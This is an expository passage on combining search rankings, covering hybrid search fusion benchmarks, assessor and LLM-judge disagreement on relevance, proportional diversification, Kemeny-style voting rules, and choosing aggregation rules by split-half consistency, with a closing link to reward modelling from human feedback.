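Weights based on past precision don't solve this problem. If the MAP figures in the table are the weights, the first two Justsystem runs have a combined weight of 0.549, still more than iit00m's 0.352.

Montague and Aslam's remedy was to filter the systems before fusing them. They removed one system at random from any pair with a similarity above 0.66, which almost eliminated the drops in performance. The filter needs no relevance labels, only several lists from each engine for the same queries. But it doesn't distinguish shared errors from shared successes, so it might also remove one of two excellent engines that found nearly all the same relevant documents. This was unlikely on TREC 9, where the average similarity was 0.162.

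### Fusion in current search systems

Fusion is now common within single search systems, which often run a keyword search and an embedding search on the same documents and merge the two result lists. This is called hybrid search. The keyword search usually uses BM25, a formula that gives higher scores to documents containing the query's words, especially rare ones. The embedding search, or dense retriever, uses a neural network to turn texts into lists of numbers and looks for documents whose numbers are close to the query's.

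Majority voting can't settle disagreements between only two lists, because the vote on every disputed pair of documents is one to one. Condorcet-fuse would have to order those pairs arbitrarily. Kemeny's rule doesn't help either, because each input list is itself a Kemeny ranking. The practical choice is between adding functions of the ranks and adding scores.

Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, reviewed the documentation of search products in September 2026. Reciprocal rank fusion is the recommended or only method in Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and a main component of LangChain, and Qdrant describes it as the safe default. By default, OpenSearch rescales scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them. Weaviate switched its default from rank fusion to score fusion after internal tests.

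Chauhan and Agarwal then compared the methods on seven public data sets. Their score fusion, called interpolation, adds 0.7 times the rescaled dense score to 0.3 times the rescaled BM25 score. The table gives NDCG for the first ten results, on a scale of 0 to 100, using a small dense retriever.

| Data set | BM25 | Dense | Reciprocal rank fusion | CombMNZ | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
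| SciFact (scientific claims) | 66.5 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 23.6 | 38.5 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 40.9 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 32.5 | 33.7 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 35.5 |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 41.4 | 59.5 | 55.5 | 57.0 | 60.3 |
| SciDocs (citations) | 15.8 | 19.7 | 19.5 | 19.8 | 20.7 |
| TREC-COVID (biomedical papers) | 65.6 | 66.6 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 71.7 |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 78.9 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 88.6 | 90.0 |

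On the five data sets where the dense retriever was clearly better than BM25, interpolation did best and reciprocal rank fusion did worse than the dense retriever alone. On the other two, where the retrievers were about equally good, reciprocal rank fusion matched interpolation on one and beat it by more than eight points on TREC-COVID, though TREC-COVID has only 50 queries.

Reciprocal rank fusion does worse than interpolation partly because ranks discard information and partly because it gives both lists equal weight. When Chauhan and Agarwal gave it the same 0.7 and 0.3 weights, it closed between 25 and 73 percent of the gap to interpolation on those five data sets. So about half of its disadvantage came from giving equal weight to lists of unequal quality.

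Interpolation beat the dense retriever on average on every data set in the table, but it gave a worse ranking on 8 to 21 percent of queries. Chauhan and Agarwal trained a program to predict when fusion would hurt, but using its predictions never gave better results than fusing every query. They recommend measuring both retrievers on 200 to 400 labelled queries, then using interpolation if the dense one is clearly better, or reciprocal rank fusion, CombMNZ or equally weighted scores if the two are close.

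Other recent work also suggests that the balance between the two parts matters most. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) tests retrievers on BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries require reasoning, where BM25 scores 14.5. Adding rescaled BM25 scores with equal weight raised one dense retriever from 14.2 to 19.1 and another from 18.3 to 23.1. Reciprocal rank fusion also helped, but by less. Two stronger retrievers got worse when combined with BM25 scores, falling from 23.3 to 21.3 and from 24.1 to 21.2. *Balancing the Blend* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests combinations of up to four kinds of search on 11 data sets and finds a similar "weakest link" effect, in which one poor component can substantially lower the accuracy of the combination. The dense component isn't always the better one, and *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), which describes an entry in a biomedical question-answering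 contest, gives BM25 the larger weight, 0.6, because that worked well on validation data.

Some systems add a further step, in which one model rescores the candidates from all the lists. Its scores share a single scale, so they don't need to be aggregated. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that one such method, which compares the query and the document word by word, consistently beat reciprocal rank fusion. Chauhan and Agarwal found that a different model improved every ranking on three of their data sets but made all of them worse on ArguAna and SciDocs.

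## When users or assessors disagree about relevance

The fusion experiments used relevance labels as the correct answer. This makes sense if a page's relevance to a query doesn't depend on who is asking. But some people who search for "java" want the programming language and others want the Indonesian island, so a page that one user needs can be useless to another.

### The probability ranking principle

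An engine that can't tell its users apart can still aim for a single order. The usual candidate is the one given by the probability ranking principle, ranking documents by the probability that each is relevant to the person who typed the query. The expected number of relevant documents among the first k results is the sum of their probabilities, so this order maximizes that number for every k, wherever the user stops reading.

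Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions. He thought its main problem was that it treats each document independently of the rest. The expected number of relevant documents is a good measure only if a relevant page helps a user who has already found five as much as a user who has found none.

Suppose 60 percent of the people who search for "java" want the programming language and 40 percent want the island. The engine has ten good pages on each topic, and any page on the right topic satisfies a user with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Each language page then has a 0.54 probability of being relevant and each island page 0.36, so ranking pages by probability of relevance fills the first ten results with language pages.

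| First page | Expected number of relevant pages | Users who find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 programming | 5.40 | 60% |
| 9 programming, 1 island | 5.22 | 96% |
| 8 programming, 2 island | 5.04 | 99.6% |
| 6 programming, 4 island | 4.68 | Over 99.9% |

The first row has the most relevant pages on average, but 40 percent of users get nothing relevant. A split of 51 to 49 would have the same effect. The order by probability of relevance is a true order of a kind, which engines could misjudge and a rule such as Kemeny's could then help to recover. However, it is an order for the average user, and people who want the island are badly served even when the engines get it exactly right. Under the majority definition of spam that Dwork and colleagues used, an engine that put an island page above a programming page would have ranked the island page too highly.

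### How often assessors disagree

Ambiguous queries are an extreme case, but assessors also disagree about ordinary ones. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) studies how much this disagreement affects the TREC evaluations. The assessor who wrote each TREC 4 query had judged the documents for it. Two other assessors then judged up to 200 of the relevant documents and up to 200 of the irrelevant ones again, chosen at random where there were more.

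Overlap is the number of documents that both assessors call relevant, divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. It was 0.42 and 0.49 between the original assessor and the two new ones. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) argues that these figures are too high, because the sample left out most of the documents that the original assessor had rejected, some of which the new assessors would have accepted. It estimates overlaps of 0.30 and 0.35 for all the judged documents. One of the new assessors accepted only about half of the documents that the original assessor had marked relevant.

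Voorhees then ranked the search systems by their average scores under different sets of labels. She compared these rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The mean was 0.938, so changing the assessors reversed the order of only about 3 percent of the pairs of systems on average. Averaging over 48 queries probably explains much of this stability, since an assessor's unusual opinions on different queries seldom all favour the same system.

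In meta-search, an engine that does well by one assessor's labels will usually do well by another's, so weights learned from either set of labels should be similar. The two assessors may still disagree about the best order of pages for a given query.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the study on 43 queries from the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track. These are short questions from Bing's logs, with no description of what the user wanted, and assessors grade each passage on a four-point scale. Eight search researchers judged the passages again, with two researchers for each query. Overlap with the original assessors was only about 0.15 on the four grades, but 0.45 to 0.48 with the grades reduced to relevant or irrelevant. The order of the systems again changed little, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.90, but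 some systems fell far in the ranking, particularly ones that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a keyword search.

Parry and colleagues also scored the new assessors as if they were search systems, by ranking the passages according to the new assessors' labels and comparing the rankings with the original labels. The best human ranking had an NDCG of 0.81 for the first ten results, and the best automatic systems reach 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher than 0.81 might therefore have learned the original assessors' opinions instead of becoming more useful to other people.

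### Labels written by language models

Human assessors are expensive, and Microsoft's Bing has used language models alongside them since late 2022. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared model and human grades using 77 entries to a TREC 2024 competition. A program called UMBRELA asked GPT-4o to grade each passage, and assessors from NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, graded the passages for 27 of the queries without its help. The assessors were stricter, calling an average of 172 of 332 passages per query irrelevant, while the model called 108 irrelevant. The systems still ranked similarly under both sets of labels, and Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the model's labels "can replace" human ones for comparing systems.

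Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagree in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. The overall correlation was 0.89, but it fell to 0.51 among the 20 best systems, which means that the two sets of labels ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs of systems differently. Researchers who want to show an improvement on the best existing systems need reliable comparisons at that level. The evidence has limits, which Clarke and Dietz partly acknowledge, because 27 queries leave a lot of room for chance. Good systems are also close together, so two human assessors might disagree about their order too.

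They also argue that automatic labeling can be circular, because a model that labels passages by relevance can also rank them, so a competitor can use the judge as part of its system. A team from Waterloo did this deliberately, pooling the results of 15 preliminary rankings and ordering them by GPT-4o's judgments. Its entry came fifth under the automatic labels and 28th under the human ones.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system reordering its results by UMBRELA's labels. The systems generally improved when judged by humans, so the labels contain useful information. But twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 on human labels, and the rankings of the top five systems under the two sets of labels were negatively correlated.

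In later studies, models come close to human assessors but do not always match them. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) finds that the larger models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other on yes-or-no labels, but that only the largest commercial models do so on graded labels. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) makes a similar comparison for searches that match images with captions, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.57 to 0.61 against each of three annotators, who scored 0.64 to 0.68 against one another. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that, in the work of Upadhyay and colleagues, the model's labels matched human labels less well when systems were compared on a single query.

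Circularity does harm only where the labels are wrong. If a system copied perfect labels, its perfect score would be accurate, so better models should reduce the problem. They can't remove it for a query like "java", where no single label is right for everybody. A model with one fixed prompt will label documents according to one interpretation or a blend of several, and every system that copies its labels will do the same.

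In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) had six models judge relevance in a range of roles. For the query "should teachers notify parents about state testing?", the roles included a single parent who campaigns for education reform and a designer of nightclub interiors. The labels mostly stayed close to the default ones and changed mainly in strictness, and the order of the systems was stable with the larger models. This could mean that point of view matters little, but Mohtadi and colleagues also cite findings that role-playing models don't reliably reproduce the variety of real assessors.

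### One fact or several

Assessors may disagree because some of them make mistakes about a single fact, or because relevance differs from user to user. Both causes can produce the same votes. Suppose 100 assessors judge a programming page for the query "java", and 60 of them call it relevant. If the page is either relevant or not, and each assessor is independently right with probability 0.6, the odds that it is relevant are 1.5^20 to 1, or about 3,300 to 1, so the other 40 assessors are almost certainly wrong. But if those 40 wanted the island, they are right that the page is not relevant to them. Adding assessors would settle the question in the first case, while in the second it would only give a more precise estimate of the share of users who find the page relevant.

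A second programming page helps to tell the cases apart. If errors are independent and both pages are relevant, an assessor gives them the same label 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If assessors differ in what they want, each gives both pages the same label every time. A strict assessor may also give matching labels by rejecting both pages. A page about the island distinguishes strictness from a difference in what assessors want, because a strict assessor would tend to reject it too, while someone who wanted the island would accept it.

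Some disagreement is plainly noise. According to slides from NIST, the same assessor's judgements vary over time, which differences between users can't explain. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites a study of legal searches by Grossman and Cormack, who concluded that most assessor errors were indisputable failures to follow the guidelines. Their sample was biased towards this conclusion, because participants in the evaluation had appealed only the judgements they thought indisputably wrong. According to the 2012 paper, nobody knew how much disagreement came from inattention, how much from different ideas of relevance and how much from different thresholds.

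Parry and colleagues asked their assessors to write down what they took each query to mean, and found examples of the last two. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one assessor imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions, and rejected almost everything. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both assessors wanted the distance or travel time from Paris, and differed mainly over whether a passage that gave neither was slightly relevant or irrelevant. Agreement was close to chance on both queries, but the assessors had different users in mind only for the first.

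Weighting assessors by accuracy, or trusting a large majority of them, makes sense only if they are all estimating the same fact. If two groups want different results, the search engine has to divide a limited number of places in the ranking between them, a problem similar to allocating seats in a parliament, for which methods already exist.

### Positions as seats

Dang and Croft (2012), in *Diversity by Proportionality*, treat the positions on a results page as seats, the meanings of a query as parties, and the popularity of each meaning as its votes. They allocate the positions by the Sainte-Laguë method, which New Zealand uses for its parliament. Each seat in turn goes to the party with the largest quotient v/(2s + 1), where v is the party's votes and s is the number of seats it already has.

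| Position | Programming (60 votes) | Island (40 votes) | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | Programming |
| 2 | 60/3 = 20 | 40 | Island |
| 3 | 20 | 40/3 = 13.3 | Programming |
| 4 | 60/5 = 12 | 13.3 | Island |
| 5 | 12 | 40/5 = 8 | Programming |

Of the first ten results, six are about programming and four about the island. The shares are also close to 60 and 40 percent higher up the page, which matters because many users stop reading early.

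A page can fit several meanings of a query, whereas a politician belongs to one party. Dang and Croft's simpler method, PM-1, assigns each page only to the meaning it fits best. Their main method, PM-2, estimates how relevant each page is to every meaning. It still gives each position to the meaning with the largest quotient, but it chooses the page by a weighted sum that also counts relevance to the other meanings.

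Suppose one page covers only programming, with relevance 0.9 to that meaning and 0 to the island, and another introduces both, with relevance 0.7 to each. With equal weights on the leading meaning and the rest, the specialised page scores 0.5 × 60 × 0.9 = 27 for the first position, and the general page scores 0.5 × 60 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 40 × 0.7 = 35. PM-2 therefore chooses the general page and assigns half a seat to each meaning.

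Dang and Croft tested the methods on 98 queries from the TREC Web tracks of 2009 and 2010, reordering the top 50 results of an ordinary search. They used α-NDCG, a version of NDCG that gives less credit for repeating information about the same meaning. With the official list of meanings for the 2010 queries, the original search scored 0.324, a leading rival called xQuAD scored 0.407, and PM-2 scored 0.455. The scores for the 2009 queries were closer together, at 0.298, 0.330 and 0.347. Sarwar, Addanki, Montazeralghaem and colleagues later used linear programming to keep the shares proportional on average, and improved on PM-2 by 5.5 percent with one way of identifying the meanings.

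The test gives little evidence about a 60 to 40 split. TREC has no data on how popular each meaning is, so Dang and Croft assumed that all the meanings of a query were equally popular. The result then depends on how someone divides the query into meanings. If the list is "java tutorial", "java download" and "java island", the island gets about a third of the places, and adding "java jobs" reduces its share to a quarter.

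PM-2 also depends on the original search. When the top 50 results covered fewer than half the meanings, it worsened more queries than it improved, because it reserved places for meanings with no relevant pages and filled those places with irrelevant pages.

Proportionality is also not the only reasonable aim. If each user needs just one good page, two island results are nearly enough, as the table of first pages showed. Users who want to compare several pages would lose more from such a small share. How to weigh their needs against those of the majority is a question of fairness, and Dang and Croft's analogy with parliament is one answer to it.

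### The squared Kemeny rule

Proportional methods also exist for combining whole rankings. Suppose the two groups of "java" users submit rankings of the twenty pages. They agree on the order within each topic, but 60 percent put all ten programming pages first and 40 percent put all ten island pages first. Kemeny's rule returns the majority's ranking unchanged. The squared Kemeny rule, which gives the mean ranking that Young rejected, minimises the sum of the squared distances instead. The two rankings disagree on 100 pairs. If the output settles k of them in the island group's favour, its average squared distance from the voters is

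0.6k² + 0.4(100 − k)²,

which is smallest at k = 40. The minority's share of the disputed pairs is therefore equal to its share of the voters.

Many rankings meet this condition, and they all tie under the rule. They all have between three and six island pages in the first ten places, but some start with four island pages and others put them below six programming pages. Dang and Croft's method controls the mix at each position, whereas the squared Kemeny rule, like Kemeny's, gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the top.

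For one profile in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, each rule has only one best output. Kemeny's rule returns b, c, a, d, e, and the squared rule returns b, c, d, e, a.

| Share of voters | Their ranking | Distance to b, c, a, d, e | Distance to b, c, d, e, a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | a, b, c, d, e | 2 | 4 |
| 30% | b, c, a, d, e | 0 | 2 |
| 10% | b, c, d, e, a | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | e, d, c, b, a | 8 | 6 |
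| Average distance | | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Average squared distance | | 20.8 | 16.8 |

As in Young's example of 41 voters, the squared rule gives more weight to the voters furthest away, here the 30 percent whose view is the opposite of the first group's. It therefore puts d and e above a, although 60 percent of the voters prefer a to both.

That is a defensible compromise between preferences but a poor estimate of a true order. If ten voters had these rankings and judged each pair correctly with probability 0.6, Kemeny's ranking would be about five times as probable as the squared one under Condorcet's noise model.

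If there is a true order, it can make sense to give one very accurate engine more weight than all the others combined, but weights can also express what somebody wants. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* gives the example of a traveller who sorts hotels 60 percent by price, 30 percent by reviews and 10 percent by location. Kemeny's rule would return the price ranking and ignore reviews and location, which is not what the traveller asked for.

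### Fixing the query and the user

A defender of the true order can reply that the query "java" is incomplete, since anyone who types it knows which meaning they want. For a user planning a trip to the island, some pages are better than others, and engines that rank them differently may again be making errors about one order. On this view, users disagree only because people with different needs type the same query.

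Some evidence supports this. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) finds that a structured description of the user's need can bring a model's labels closer to human ones on TREC's 2019 and 2020 queries, though the gain depends heavily on the prompt used to write the description. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) goes further by having a model write a short Python program for each topic that decides which documents are relevant. People can read and revise the program, so the standard is at least explicit, and users with different needs could in principle have different programs.

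However, human assessors still disagree when they have a description of what the user wanted. The TREC 4 queries that Voorhees used came with such descriptions, and the overlap between assessors was below one half. Parry and colleagues found about the same overlap on yes-or-no labels for queries with no description. They also gave assessors a fixed description for three queries, one easy, one middling and one difficult, but they mainly compared agreement between the three, so the results don't show how much the descriptions helped. The disagreement that remains once the need is clear may be noise or differences in strictness, which are compatible with a true order.

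Even for one user with one clear need, the best list may not follow the order of relevance. If the two most relevant pages are copies of each other, the second adds nothing, and a slightly less relevant page would be more useful in second place. Robertson identified this dependence between documents, which is separate from disagreement between people.

The reply also works only if the engine can identify what the user wants. A search engine may be able to infer this from earlier searches or a longer query, but a meta-search engine that receives only the word "java" has to show both groups the same page.

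## Choosing a rule when it is unclear whether a true order exists

A search engine may not know whether its sources disagree because some of them are wrong or because users want different things, but it still has to combine their lists. Maximum likelihood estimation needs a noise model, which assumes a true order. Axioms can be used to choose a rule without that assumption, but by Arrow's theorem no rule satisfies all the attractive ones, so someone has to decide which to give up. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the rankings themselves to choose the rule.

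Their method, aggregation by consistency, needs a profile and a list of candidate rules:

1. Toss a coin for each voter to divide the profile into two groups.
2. Run every candidate rule on each group separately and measure how much its two outputs disagree.
3. Repeat this for many random splits and choose the rule with the smallest average disagreement.

The method chooses the rule f that minimises the expected value of D(f(R₁), f(R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the two parts of the profile. D is the Kendall tau distance plus half a point for each pair of items tied in at least one of the outputs.

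The idea comes partly from peer review. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two panels judge the same papers. The panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted papers, which researchers took as a sign that the process was arbitrary.

### A split worked by hand

Suppose that two voters rank a, b, c, two rank a, c, b, and two rank b, c, a. Berker and colleagues use this pattern to compare plurality with veto, which ranks items higher the fewer last places they get. Borda's rule is a useful third rule to compare. Suppose coin tosses assign both a, b, c voters and one b, c, a voter to group 1, and the other three voters to group 2.

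| Rule | Output for group 1 | Output for group 2 | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a, b, c | a, b, c | 0 |
| Borda's rule | a and b tied, then c | a, c, b | 1.5 |
| Veto | b, a, c | c, a, b | 3 |

The average disagreement over all 64 ways the coins can fall is 0.77 for plurality, 1.39 for Borda's rule and 2.44 for veto, so the method chooses plurality. Each item has two last places in the full profile, so if veto orders two items one way in group 1, it must order them the opposite way in group 2. First places, however, are uneven. Item a has four, b has two and c has none, so both groups tend to show the same pattern.

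### Which rules may compete

A rule that always returned a, b, c, whatever the votes, would have no disagreement and win every time. Berker and colleagues therefore admit only rules that treat all items alike and all voters alike. This excludes the fixed ranking but still allows a rule that always declares every item tied, so each tied pair adds half a point of disagreement. In the six-voter example, the all-tied rule would score 1.5, which is also the average disagreement between two random orders of three items.

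Berker and colleagues then ask which conditions a method for choosing rules should meet. Reversal symmetry, which concerns scoring rules, requires that if every voter reverses their ranking, a method that chose plurality must choose veto, and vice versa. Plurality-shuffling consistency covers profiles in which only first places carry information. If a profile is copied many times with the lower places shuffled so that every arrangement appears equally often, and plurality produces no ties, the method should choose plurality.

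Aggregation by consistency meets both conditions. With enough copies, it chooses plurality for the shuffled profile, because every other scoring rule is also affected by chance differences between the groups' lower places. But a method that chooses the rule whose output gives voters the most total satisfaction must fail the shuffling condition, because all scoring rules return the same ranking for the full shuffled profile and therefore give the same satisfaction.

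No method that treats voters alike can satisfy union consistency, reversal symmetry and the shuffling condition together. Union consistency requires that if the method chooses some of the same rules for two sets of voters, it chooses exactly those shared rules for the combined set. Suppose the method is choosing between plurality and veto. In one profile, two voters rank a, b, c and one ranks b, a, c. In the other, two rank c, b, a and one ranks b, c, a. After enough copying and shuffling, the method must choose plurality alone for each profile, so union consistency requires it to choose plurality alone for the two shuffled profiles combined. But the combined profile contains all six orders equally often, so reversing every ballot leaves it unchanged, and reversal symmetry then rules out choosing plurality without veto.

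An item can also fall in the ranking because it gained support, even if this can't happen under any of the candidate rules. In a four-item example, the method chooses veto, which returns a, b, c, d. When a fifth of the voters move b up one place, the method switches to plurality, which returns d, c, b, a, so b drops from second to third. Any method that treats voters alike and satisfies reversal symmetry can produce such drops. In tests on simulated and real rankings, both kinds of failure were rare, usually below 5 percent with ten or more items, although these drops were more common when the ballots were random.

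Choosing the rule from the data doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem. If the list of candidate rules and the way to break ties between them are fixed, the whole procedure is itself an aggregation rule. It satisfies unanimity if every candidate rule does, because unanimity concerns one profile at a time. This doesn't carry over to IIA, because IIA compares two profiles and the procedure may use different rules for them. If all the candidate rules return rankings, respect unanimity and treat voters alike, the procedure must violate IIA.

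### Computation and simulated rankings

With a short list of fast rules, the method only has to run each rule on each split. The problem is harder when every possible scoring rule is a candidate. Berker and colleagues prove that, even for one given split, deciding whether some scoring rule makes the two groups agree completely is NP-complete. Approximating the smallest disagreement to within a fixed factor is no easier, because the algorithm would have to find zero whenever zero was possible. In their experiments, they searched for good scoring rules by repeated small adjustments, usually with ten random splits.

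A simulation tested the method where a true order does exist, using 100 voters and 100 items, with each voter ranking ten items. Half the profiles followed the Mallows model. The rest followed the Plackett–Luce model, in which a voter fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next item with a probability proportional to its strength. Rules with less disagreement between groups also came closer to the true order. Under each model, the maximum likelihood rule had the least disagreement and came closest to the true order. This rule was Kemeny's for Mallows rankings and the Plackett–Luce estimate for the others. Choosing the rule with the least disagreement would therefore have given the right estimator without knowledge of which noise model had produced the votes.

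### Real rankings

The first real data set consists of review scores for 119 proposals to use a telescope. Berker and colleagues split each proposal's scores into two halves 1,000 times, and each time ranked the proposals separately from the combined scores in each half. The average disagreement between the two rankings was 36.4 percent of its maximum with the mean score, 37.1 percent with the median, 40.9 percent with the highest score and 44.4 percent with the lowest. Two random orders would average 50 percent, so even the mean was far from reliable with only three or four scores in each half.

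Researchers compared rules using two rounds of proposal reviews for the ALMA radio telescope. Each round had more than 1,600 proposals, and each reviewer ranked ten. Borda's rule, the Plackett–Luce estimate and the best scoring rule they found were about equally consistent. ALMA researchers had considered discarding each proposal's best and worst rank before applying Borda's rule, to protect against outliers, but this made the results less consistent. Kemeny's rule also did notably worse. This may mean that the Mallows model suits these reviewers badly, but each Kemeny computation was stopped after 15 minutes, so its output may not have been the true Kemeny ranking.

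They also studied 25 local elections in the United States that had used instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote. In 21 of them, at least one rule had no disagreement, though it was not always the same rule. Instant-runoff voting was the least consistent rule in some elections. In Formula One, where each race acts as a voter, both changes to the points system between 1991 and 2018 made the season rankings more consistent.

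### Why agreement between halves is not accuracy

Berker and colleagues compare their method to a result in statistics. The variance of an estimate is half the expected squared difference between two independent copies of it, so among unbiased estimates, the one that varies least is the most accurate. They treat the requirement that a rule be fair to items and voters as the counterpart of being unbiased, but a fair rule can't remove mistakes from the votes. If every search engine wrongly ranks a spam page first, any reasonable rule will put that page at the top for both groups of engines. The groups will also agree more if engines copy one another, even though copying adds no evidence.

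With a large electorate, rules that elect different candidates can each be consistent. In Maskin's example from the Republican primaries, Trump has the most first places, but a majority prefers Kasich to each of his rivals. If 100,000 people vote, the shares in two random halves will be almost identical. Plurality will put Trump first in both halves nearly every time, and Kemeny's rule will put Kasich first in both. Neither rule has appreciable disagreement between the halves, so the method is little help in choosing between them. This may explain why zero disagreement was so common in the local elections.

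Meta-search has the opposite problem, too few voters. When a search system merges only two lists, the coin tosses put one list in each group half the time, and most rules then return each group's list unchanged. Otherwise both lists land in the same group, the empty group's output counts as a complete tie, and every rule gets the same score. The method therefore can't distinguish between most rules. Low overlap between the lists is another difficulty. For incomplete rankings, Berker and colleagues weight each item by how evenly its appearances are split between the two groups, so a page returned by only one engine always gets a weight of zero. In the experiment by Dwork and colleagues, two-thirds of the pages came from a single engine. Averaging over many queries would reduce the effect of chance, but those pages would still not count.

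The method also takes the rankings as given. If voters know that their ballots will help to choose the rule, they may rank differently.

### Strong, weak and absent consensus

Before choosing a rule, it helps to check whether the rankings agree enough for any combined order to mean much. *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking* (Ali and Meila, 2011) distinguishes three situations. With strong consensus, the rankings cluster around one central order, and simple methods such as Borda's rule find the Kemeny ranking. With weak consensus, the rankings agree only slightly, or only about some positions, usually the top ones. For example, the results of 16 runs of World Cup giant slalom races agreed about the best skiers but not about the rest. With no consensus, the rankings are almost random or form separate groups, and adding a single ranking can change the Kemeny ranking completely.

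To test for weak consensus, Ali and Meila add up the votes on the losing side of every pairwise majority. Every order contradicts at least this many votes. If Borda's ranking contradicts many more, consensus is probably weak and a slower search may find a better order. If the two numbers are close, consensus is either strong or absent. The total helps to distinguish these two cases, because without consensus it approaches half of all pairwise votes as the number of voters grows. As another check, they suggest rerunning a fast rule on slightly different samples of the voters.

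The Web data came from four search engines and 37 queries. Consensus was weak, especially in the lower ranks, and some queries had several Kemeny rankings. This is partly due to how the lists were prepared. Each engine supplied 100 results, and pages found only by other engines were added below these in random order. Queries averaged 315 pages, so about two-thirds of a typical list was in random order.

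When there is no consensus, Ali and Meila recommend saying so. If somebody still has to make a decision, they would use a quick and understandable rule, since a lower count of disagreements means little then. If the aim is to describe what voters think, they would report that no single ranking captures their views and look for voting blocs.

In the extreme case, two equal groups have opposite rankings, such as 30 voters who rank a, b, c and 30 who rank c, b, a. Every pair ties at 30 to 30, so every order is a Kemeny ranking. Aggregation by consistency doesn't help much either. Plurality and veto each have an average disagreement of about 0.95, against 2.85 for Borda's rule, so the method would choose both plurality and veto. But plurality puts b last, because it is nobody's first choice, and veto puts b first, because it is nobody's last. Whether b is a good compromise depends on what the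 vote is for.

### What a poor fit shows

A true order can exist even when voters show no consensus. In one of Ali and Meila's simulations, 100 voters ranked 50 items under the Mallows model and ordered neighbouring items correctly only 50.025 percent of the time. Their votes contained almost no information about the true order, which contradicted about 6 percent more pairwise votes than the best order found in the simulation. Strong consensus doesn't show that a true order exists either, since people with similar tastes also produce similar rankings.

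A poor fit shows that the voters' errors, if they are errors, don't follow the assumed pattern. If 60 voters had produced each of the six orders ten times, every pair would tie at 30 to 30, as it does with the two opposed groups. Kemeny's rule uses only these pairwise counts, so it can't distinguish the two cases, but a researcher can by looking at the complete ballots. Equally accurate voters who make independent errors would almost never return only two opposite orders, so there are probably two groups. The ballots don't show whether the groups want different things or one of them has repeated the same mistake. To find out, a researcher needs other evidence, such as what each voter was looking for.

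Berker and colleagues give human feedback on AI models as an example of a setting where a single truth is doubtful. People compare pairs of a model's responses, a program uses the comparisons to score each response, and developers train the model to produce responses with high scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual scores are maximum likelihood estimates, which treat disagreement as noise around a common truth, although people may have "legitimate differences of opinion". It also proves that when the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, standard methods can violate even a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) finds that more flexible scoring formulas can fail in the same way, but that evenly spread comparisons prevent this under idealised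 assumptions. On real data, a method from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) violated unanimous and majority preferences 16 percent less often than the standard maximum likelihood fit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the standard fit ranks responses exactly as Borda's rule does. Developers who use it to estimate a shared truth are therefore also applying a voting rule.
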